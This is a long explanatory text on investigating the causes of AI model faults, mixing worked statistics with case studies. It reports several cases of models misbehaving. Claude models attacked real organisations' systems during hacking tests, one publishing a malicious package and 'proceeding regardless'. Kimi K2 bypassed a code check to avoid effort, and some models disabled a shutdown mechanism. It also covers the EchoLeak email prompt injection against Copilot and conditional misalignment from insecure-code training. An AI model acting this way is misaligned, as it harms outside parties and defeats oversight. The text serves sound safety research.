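A model can seem sound under one prompt and badly faulty under another, even though its weights are the same. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security holes. Earlier research had found that training on such code alone can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The team asked the new models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the bad answers.

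Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were bad, even from models whose training mixture was 90 per cent insecure code. When the team added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template, 22.3 per cent of answers were bad from models trained on 20 per cent insecure code, and 25 per cent from those trained on 90 per cent. The prompt resembled the code in the training data but did not ask for anything harmful. Further training did not reliably fix this either, since models later trained on 10,000 examples of good chat could still give bad answers when a prompt related to code.

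These experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test emergency prompts, but the results still give a good reason to distrust such prompts. If complaints stop after a prompt change, the lab has learned only that the weights behave acceptably under that prompt. Customers who use the model through the API may use a different prompt, or none.

The goblins are a harmless case of this. When staff noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning them in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added a prompt instruction against it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. A lab should record such an instruction as containment and keep testing the weights without it until the lab has corrected the cause.

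### Turning complaints into a rate

After GPT-5.1 came out, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common the words were before. A usable problem statement gives the number of faulty replies and the number of replies examined. Complaints can't supply these numbers, because many users never complain and some like the fault or don't notice it. The lab has to grade a random sample of replies.

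Investigators also have to state whether they are counting faulty replies or faulty conversations. If 0.8 per cent of replies are faulty and faults are independent, a conversation of five replies has a 4 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty reply, and a conversation of fifty has a 33 per cent chance. An investigator who counts faulty conversations may therefore conclude that long conversations cause the fault, when they only give it more chances to occur.

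The next step is to break the rate down by model version, server type, language, conversation length and date to fill in the is/is-not table. Server type matters because the same model may run on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how three separate bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Claude, which is served on three hardware platforms.

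Dates can separate overlapping faults. In Claude Code, the default for how long the model reasons was lower from 4 March to 7 April 2026, the bug deleted earlier reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, and the word limits applied from 16 to 20 April. Each affected different users, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Breaking the degradation down by date and model would probably have helped, because only the word limits applied to the newest model, Opus 4.7, and none of the three faults was present for some days in mid-April, at least for users who had installed the latest version.

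Here is an example with invented numbers. An office assistant sometimes tells users that it has sent an email when it has not. Complaints rise after the company releases a new model on 2 June, so most of the staff blame the new model. Reviewers grade 100,000 random replies from each version, all from the second half of June:

| | Type A servers | Type B servers | All servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 47 of 90,000 (0.05%) | 83 of 10,000 (0.83%) | 130 of 100,000 (0.13%) |
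| New model | 6 of 10,000 (0.06%) | 738 of 90,000 (0.82%) | 744 of 100,000 (0.74%) |

On servers of the same type, the two versions do equally badly. The new model looks almost six times worse in the last column only because the company runs most of that model's traffic on type B servers. If the new weights had caused the increase, reviewers should have found about 74 false claims in the 10,000 replies from type A servers. They found six, which rules out the new weights as the main cause. A smaller sample from earlier in the month shows that the rate on type B servers jumped on 9 June, the day engineers updated the serving software there. The release had been a week earlier. The rates hardly differ by language.

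The problem statement can now read: "Since 9 June, about 0.8 per cent of replies from type B servers have falsely claimed that an email was sent, against 0.05 per cent from type A, with both models and in every language." It leaves out the software update, which is still only a suspected cause. The difference could also arise because the company sends a different kind of customer to type B servers, and engineers would have to run the same requests on both types to find out.

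### Faults that will not reproduce, and cases nobody reported

An engineer who enters the user's prompt often gets a good answer. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One changed how an internal server queued messages, and the other changed how the tool displayed the model's reasoning. The display change happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

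The first thing to try is restoring the user's exact conditions, including the build, the settings, the state of the session and any experiments the account was part of. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the random seed, the documents the model retrieved, the state of its tools and the route the request took through the provider's servers. Some of this may be gone. For example, Trout and colleagues note that a web page that misled an agent may have since changed or disappeared.

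The engineer should then run the saved conversation many times. If the fault occurs in 1 per cent of runs, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once, while ten runs have only a 10 per cent chance. The engineer should also read the intermediate steps. In its 2025 account of the infrastructure bugs, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a test of final answers won't detect.

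A complaint may be true even if the lab finds no evidence for it, and the lab can still look for similar complaints. The goblin investigation began this way. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar, so OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. A later search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

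A word search can find replies that mention goblins, but finding flattery or false claims requires a person or another model to read each reply. Suppose 80 of 10,000 replies are faulty, and a checking model catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It will flag 72 faulty replies and 99 good ones. People therefore have to check the flagged replies, since more than half are good, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many faulty ones the model missed.

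### The records an investigator needs

Some evidence disappears within seconds, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how fast it decays. The memory of the chips running the model comes first, because the next request may overwrite it and nobody can realistically recover it afterwards. Next is the full context, meaning everything the model was given for that reply, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Unless the serving software logs it, it is usually lost when the request ends. Weights and training data are the most stable. The investigator should save whatever is within reach in that order, and needs at least:

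- the exact weights, with a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does), so that nobody later tests a different version under the same name;
- a dated history of system prompts, harness code, serving software and experiments;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word;
- full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning and copies of the pages it read;
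- tool logs with every call, result and error;
- training logs, with the data, reward signals and checkpoints behind each version.

For an agent, which acts over many steps, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the incident as a trajectory and recording how much freedom the agent had along the way.

The records must also be safe from later editing. American stockbrokers must keep electronic records either on storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can restore the original. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) argues for similar protection of agents' logs, and treats any record the agent can rewrite as the agent's own account. Such an account has limited value in any case, because an explanation "records what the agent said" (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026). An investigator who wants to establish where an agent got the account number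 for a bank transfer has to find the number in the saved inputs.

### System, context and cognition

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the fullest guide to which records help identify which causes. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate human error, and sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are the same wherever the agent is used, and include the training data, training method, system prompt and scaffolding (the paper's word for much of the harness). Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a good choice correctly. The term is not meant to imply that an agent thinks as people do.

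These groups cut across the data, training and deployment rows used above. System factors include data, training and part of deployment, while contextual factors are the rest of deployment. Cognitive errors describe the problem better than they explain it, since Ezell and colleagues say they arise from the other two groups. The framework also has no separate branch for why a check failed. Trout and colleagues, who adopt it for insurers, add a review of the organisation's decisions, such as whether it ignored warnings from testing before release.

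Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The contextual factor was the email, and the system factor was scaffolding that filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot's model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. These errors would probably need different fixes, and the public advisories don't contain the logs or reasoning that might show which one occurred. Even the reasoning might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

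They advise labs to report the exact model and system version, the non-sensitive settings and the tools, with a redacted log. Labs should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, along with change logs for each version, and give these records to investigators on request. For serious incidents, labs should also be ready to provide secure access to the system itself.

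### Privacy

Complete logs contain people's medical questions, business secrets and family quarrels. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers have nothing stored, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period if the lab can extend it once an investigation starts, and suggest longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

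Thirty days is a short time to keep conversations when an investigation is slow. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in November 2025 but connected them to the "Nerdy" personality only some months later, after GPT-5.4. Under a 30-day limit, the November conversations would have been deleted by then. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that this leaves unclear whether prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning count as records to be kept. Data protection law, however, favours collecting as little data as possible.

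Engineers also need permission to read the conversations that are kept. In the 2025 account that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. In April 2026 it thanked users of Claude Code's feedback command for making it possible to find the faults. Such feedback gives engineers examples they can read, but it comes only from people who noticed something wrong, so engineers cannot use it to calculate how often a fault occurs.

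To measure how often a fault occurs, a lab could have a model grade a random sample of conversations and show staff only the counts for each version, server type and date. The lab could keep those counts long after deleting the conversations, but they would not help with a fault that nobody had thought to count. It would therefore still need to keep some full conversations for longer, preferably from users who have agreed to it.

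## Testing for causes in deployment

An investigator should normally test the deployment row of the grid first, because those tests only require running the same model again with a different prompt, tool or server. If a run costs two cents, a thousand runs cost $20. Testing a cause in training can mean training a model again.

Fixed weights also narrow the search, because training cannot explain why a model answers well in July and badly in August with the same weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic made this argument in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its release. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), he wrote that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and concluded, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." He may have been right about Claude 3, but an unchanged file rules out only the weights as a cause, and a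 year later Anthropic's servers did start to handle the same request in different ways.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test is a comparison between two set-ups that differ in one element:

1. Collect the saved requests that produced the fault, with everything the model received, and add a random sample of ordinary requests.
2. Run them in the faulty set-up and measure how often the fault occurs. If it never occurs, the tester has not recreated the conditions, and there is nothing to compare.
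3. Change one element and leave the rest alone.
4. Run both set-ups many times over the same hours, and have the answers graded by someone who does not know which set-up produced them.
5. Change the element back. The fault should return.

An engineer can test a prompt by removing a line, and test the harness by sending the same text straight to the model through the API. To test the server type, the engineer sends the same requests to both kinds of hardware. To test a tool, the engineer replaces its live result with a saved one, which shows whether the model went wrong by itself or because the tool returned a bad result.

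Changing one element at a time can miss a cause when another element produces the same fault. If two lines of a prompt can each produce the fault on their own, removing only one leaves the fault in place, so the engineer has to remove both.

### Searching a history of changes by halves

A product may have gone through dozens of changes since it last worked well. If engineers know the order of 64 changes, they can find the one that caused the fault in about six tests, whereas testing each change separately could take up to 64. They first rebuild the product as it stood after the 32nd change and test it. If the fault appears, one of the first 32 changes introduced it. Otherwise, one of the last 32 did. Each further test halves the remaining changes until only one is left. Six halvings reduce 64 changes to one, and doubling the list adds only one more test.

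A binary search through the changes works if every test gives a clear answer, as it would for a program that always crashes. A model's output is partly random, so a test can give the wrong answer. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the changes, where it will end at one that did not cause the harm. If each test is right 90 per cent of the time, all six tests in a search are right only 53 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, all six are right 94 per cent of the time.

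The number of runs needed for such a test depends on how much the fault changes the failure rate. If the good version fails in a share *p*₀ of runs and the bad version in a share *p*₁, the number is roughly

*n* ≈ *z*² (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *z* is 2.33 for a test that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the change raised the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent, each test takes about 1,000 runs and the whole search 6,000, or $120 at two cents a run. If it raised the rate only from 1 to 1.2 per cent, each test takes nearly 60,000 runs and the search costs about $7,000. That is still cheap for a lab, but grading 350,000 answers is another matter.

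It helps to shorten the list of possible causes before testing them. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a tracker his team built to record big changes across the company. When an incident starts, the team asks Claude which changes happened around the same time. If one looks suspicious and is easy to undo, they undo it and see whether the errors stop.

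### Three faults on Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the serving software:

| Fault | What it did | Share of requests | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began 5 August; engineers fixed the routing logic on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September |
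| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code | No figure published | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the candidates | No figure published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, likely for some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Began 25–26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

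A Sonnet 4 user in the last week of August could have encountered any of the three bugs. The bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, which produced what Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

"Sticky" routing added to the confusion. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Sticky routing can also spoil a test, because a thousand replays through one connection may all reach the same server and provide very little evidence about the others.

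The route offered a good is/is-not comparison, because the same model worked much better for customers who reached it another way. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests sent through Amazon's cloud service, but stayed below 0.0004 per cent of those sent through Google's.

A binary search through recent changes could easily have led to the wrong one here. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. Undoing that change would have brought the misrouting rate back to about 0.8 per cent but left the routing error of 5 August in place. Anthropic did not connect the complaints even to the load-balancing change at the time, because it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

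The compiler bug was older than the change that exposed it. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely word. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in a fast approximate method of picking the top candidates. A binary search through the changes would have ended at the one made on 26 August, which was the right one to undo. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

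Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch these bugs. The company now also runs quality evaluations continuously on its live production systems, the only place where this kind of routing error exists. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the more interesting gap was the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. He has a point, because a test comparing the approximate method's top candidate with the exact one would have needed no statistics about answer quality. However, it might also have missed a bug this dependent on surrounding conditions.

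Users were better at detecting the problem. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 also had three separate causes, but these were in the product around the model, and only the first two overlapped. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers running the model were unaffected, which ruled out most of the causes suspected the previous year.

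On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had found that medium was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the medium default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

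The bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning (26 March to 10 April) probably explains a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out too fast. Each deletion changed the text sent to the model, so the servers could no longer reuse work saved from the previous turn. The prompt line limiting the length of answers was in place later, from 16 to 20 April.

The evidence for the three changes is uneven. Engineers measured the effect of the prompt line by removing it, and they found the bug in the code. For the reasoning setting, they had users' complaints and their own earlier tests. They had made that change on purpose, so calling it a defect is a judgement about a trade-off. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, about three weeks before the bug existed, so the first complaints must have had another cause, most likely the new default reasoning setting.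 The company does not estimate how much of the decline each change caused.

Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### Grok and the faulty instructions

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to people on the social network X. Twice in 2025, xAI attributed offensive posts by Grok to changes in deployment.

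On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the edit had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company did not say how someone had obtained such access or why nobody noticed at first.

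Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was responsible. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, cites a company statement tying the Holocaust comment to the unauthorised edit and asks what checks xAI had then put in place.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated instructions added to Grok's input, not the underlying model. According to its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of Grok added the instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the instructions led Grok to copy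 the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

This is a believable account of what changed on those two nights, but an instruction to match the tone of a post contains no antisemitism. That had to come from the posts in the model's context and from what it had learned, and the model had to follow the instruction even when the result was hateful. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which describes the model at least as much as the prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concluded that training and the material Grok gathers had probably both played a part. The May edit is closer to a case of harm caused purely by deployment because, by xAI's account, the edit dictated the answer and the model mainly followed it.

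xAI could have measured the model's share by giving the July instructions to another model as well. Suppose the rates of hateful replies were these (the numbers are invented):

| | Without the old instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's weights | 0.01% | 4% |
| Another model's weights | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The instructions would then have set off the behaviour in both models, but far more often in Grok, and Grok's weights would need an entry of their own in the grid. If the other model had also reached 4 per cent, the instructions would look bad enough to explain most of the harm, at least for models of that generation. Removing them stops the posts in either case. It does not protect anyone from the next instruction that happens to have the same effect. (Dividing the blame exactly between causes that act together is a harder problem.)

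Another possible cause was also in deployment. Czopek writes that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Counting hateful posts between that change and 11 p.m. on 7 July would help to distinguish the two possible causes. If such posts were already common, the upstream code cannot be the whole explanation.

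The measures announced in May targeted people editing the prompt, but the July instructions came in through code. Someone reviewing only the prompt file could have approved it without seeing those instructions. A lab therefore has to save and test the complete text that reaches the model.

### When the customer built the harness

Many products run on a lab's model inside a harness that another company wrote. Neither side can test everything, because the company has the prompt, the tools and the logs, and the lab has the weights and the servers.

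A customer can test for some causes itself by removing prompt lines, replaying saved tool results, going back to an older version of its harness, or sending the same requests to another model. It can also reach the same model through another cloud provider, which in August 2025 would have avoided nearly all the misrouting. It cannot see which server answered or what software that server was running. If these tests suggest that the likely cause is on the lab's side, the customer should send the lab the complete failing requests, since the lab may not have kept copies. The lab can then run them on known servers without the harness.

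Users can detect a change from logs alone. Stella Laurenzo audited 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning in Claude Code and found that it had become shallower. InfoQ writes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later named, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. But two of those causes, the lower default and the deleted reasoning, overlapped for nearly two weeks, and a user with only session files would have struggled to tell them apart.

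Outsiders can go further if they have the harness's code. OpenAI's engineers spent part of October 2025 investigating complaints about its coding tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that they had found no single large cause, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. In January 2026 a user reported a fault in a security measure that ran at startup, which had been in the released tool since 1 October. By the user's own account (johnzfitch, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*), the report included a reproduction and benchmarks, and the fix followed quickly. OpenAI's investigation had thus left a real fault in place for another ten weeks, though the report does not show that this fault caused the complaints.

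### Asking a model to find the cause

Labs increasingly use their own models for this work. OpenAI's team says it could not have done its Codex investigation without Codex. Palcuie finds Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at explaining it.

Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when server errors were rising. Claude queried the logs, traced the errors to the code that handles images, and noticed that one failing request contained 22 images. It then found about 200 accounts sending the same thing. They were among some 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of which had not yet sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud, while Palcuie says he would have filed it as an ordinary bug.

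The failure he describes involves a cache of intermediate results, which saves the servers from processing a whole conversation again for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, so internal requests roughly double just as errors appear. Whenever Claude was shown the graph, it said that demand had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this pattern to its instructions, but he expects it to make the same mistake with other patterns, and he worries that new colleagues will believe it. Checking the number of user requests would separate the two explanations here, because demand has not grown if users are sending no more requests than before.

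He sees the same haste when Claude drafts incident reports. It names one root cause when there were several, and it lacks information such as why nobody tested the backup database. His team now tells it to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as final until people have filled the gaps.

Models have improved since Palcuie's talk in March 2026. In April, Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change that had deleted Claude's reasoning. When given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless changes, which an engineer with 64 changes to search would need to know before trusting its pick. Engineers should put a change flagged by a model through the same comparison as any other suspect.

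## Testing for causes in training

If a fault persists after engineers change the prompt, the tools and the servers one by one, it probably comes from the weights, and they have to work out what in training caused it. They can't remove the effect of a single training task from a finished model, and retraining is expensive, so they usually gather cheaper evidence first.

The fullest public example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. No customer was using the models.

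### Four incidents and a first explanation

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

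| Model | What happened, in general terms | What its written reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | Nearly always that it was a simulation |
| An internal research model | Entered an outside system after its assigned target had shut down | That it was a simulated copy, until the model recognised a real company and stopped |
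| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | That it was real, but part of the exercise |
| An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after it had broken its own target and failed to abort the task | That it was part of the exercise |

The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, before the company knew about the Opus 4.6 case. In it, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which puts the cause in the deployment row of the grid. The models had been told in their prompt that there was no internet access, so they had mistaken real systems for part of the test. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three,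 had stopped without being told to.

A reasonable early guess was that a model attacks a target only because it thinks the target is fake. This can be tested by giving the model good evidence that the target is real. If the guess is right, the model should stop attacking.

### Searching for more cases

An investigator needs to count the cases before explaining any of them. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and had found three incidents by 24 July.

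The search had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside inquiry by the evaluation organisation METR. It included the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

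The second search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. If it caught only half of all such incidents, it had a 6 per cent chance of catching all four. If it caught three quarters, the chance was 32 per cent, so it could still have missed one incident in four. These figures also assume that the known cases did not influence the design of the search, and such influence would be hard to avoid.

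The search counts accidents, and an accident of this kind requires both a reckless model and an open connection. The first stage would have missed equally reckless behavior in a properly sealed exercise, although the transcript would be just as useful to someone looking for a cause in training.

### Telling a mistake from misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a harmful action. It distinguishes mistakes, where the system didn't realise it was causing harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly went against the user's intent. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to speed up the program, requiring a person to approve deletions should be enough. If it knew what it was doing, it will look for a way round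 that rule.

The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The models had received conflicting instructions, and the behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority.

Investigators read the model's written reasoning to get ideas about its motive, then change the situation in ways that would alter the behaviour if an idea were right. *Model Incrimination* applies this method to six practice cases. It has no way of checking its answers against the truth, so it relies on several independent experiments agreeing.

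Researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work. The library was full of old errors that blocked the save, and in 13 per cent of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them. Its reasoning contained remarks about how much work it would take to fix the errors. The model cheated less as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The shortcut was therefore deliberate, at least in the sense that the model was avoiding effort and had not misunderstood the task.

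The researchers had more difficulty establishing whether the model also knew that the user would object. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would examine its work, and it did not choose a narrower review after cheating. This is weak evidence against a cover-up. The model may have suspected a test or misread the choice, or it may have been willing to cheat but not to hide it.

A model's defence of its own conduct is poor evidence in these cases. According to a reader's comment under *Why did my model do that?*, a report on earlier investigations of this kind, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about its own action, but never when asked about the same action by someone else.

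Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5. It showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions, and it reversed at least one of those judgements a step later. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

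### Resampling with edited evidence

Anthropic investigated the behaviour by restarting the models from chosen points in the recorded transcripts. Rerunning a model repeatedly from an unedited transcript shows how often it repeats the behaviour. Investigators can then edit the transcript and rerun the model to test whether the behaviour depended on what they changed.

Anthropic reran the research model, with nothing edited, from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. Each run lasted up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of them, so its original stop had largely been luck. This result was enough to undermine the July account. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. The chance is much lower if a model that has decided to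 continue tends to keep going. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic then changed the company's name to a fictitious one, and the research model never backed off. Anthropic also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model backed off every time when the opening described the systems as real, and never when it described them as simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 per cent. This control shows that inserting text can change the behaviour somewhat, whatever the text is.

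The July explanation fit Mythos 5 least well. Anthropic went back to the point just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. With these signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of runs, about the same rate as without them. In one run it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

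The model mostly stopped only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. That statement stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns had followed.

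Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on notices and instructions than on proof that its target was real. It already wrote that the target was real, so Anthropic did not expect further proof to matter. Adding a record of the company's registration barely changed how often the model acted against the target, from 69 per cent to 67. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The same misconfiguration had exposed different weaknesses in different models, so there was probably no single training cause.

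By the end of August, Anthropic had moved some way from its July position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. In September the company called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The misconfiguration is still a cause, because the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. But the grid should now also have an entry under training, at least for the three models Anthropic resampled.

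The experiments do not settle whether Mythos 5 made a mistake or knew it was doing wrong. Anthropic also used a tool that turns the activity inside a model into a plain-language description. In 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that it was real. These descriptions can be false, so Anthropic treats this result as weak, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The behaviour falls between the two definitions, since a model that keeps arguing itself into the convenient answer is neither honestly confused nor clearly aware that it is doing wrong. The essay on model forensics acknowledges that one part of a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, in which case the question of what the model "knew" may have no clear answer.

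Resampling has practical weaknesses too. The restarted model inherits everything it did earlier in the transcript, which may push it to continue. The method also relies on one model to simulate the tools and another to grade the results. And an edit that doesn't change the behaviour may still have removed one of its causes. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company that, according to its own files, sold surveillance technology for use in Myanmar. The model told the investors about this in 65 per cent of runs, which fell to 35 per cent when the ethical content was removed from the files. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did once the researchers had removed several other motives.

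Most importantly, all these runs use the weights of a model that has already been trained. Resampling can show that Mythos 5's behaviour depended very little on whether it thought the target was real, but Anthropic had to look at the model's training to learn why.

### Comparing versions and checkpoints

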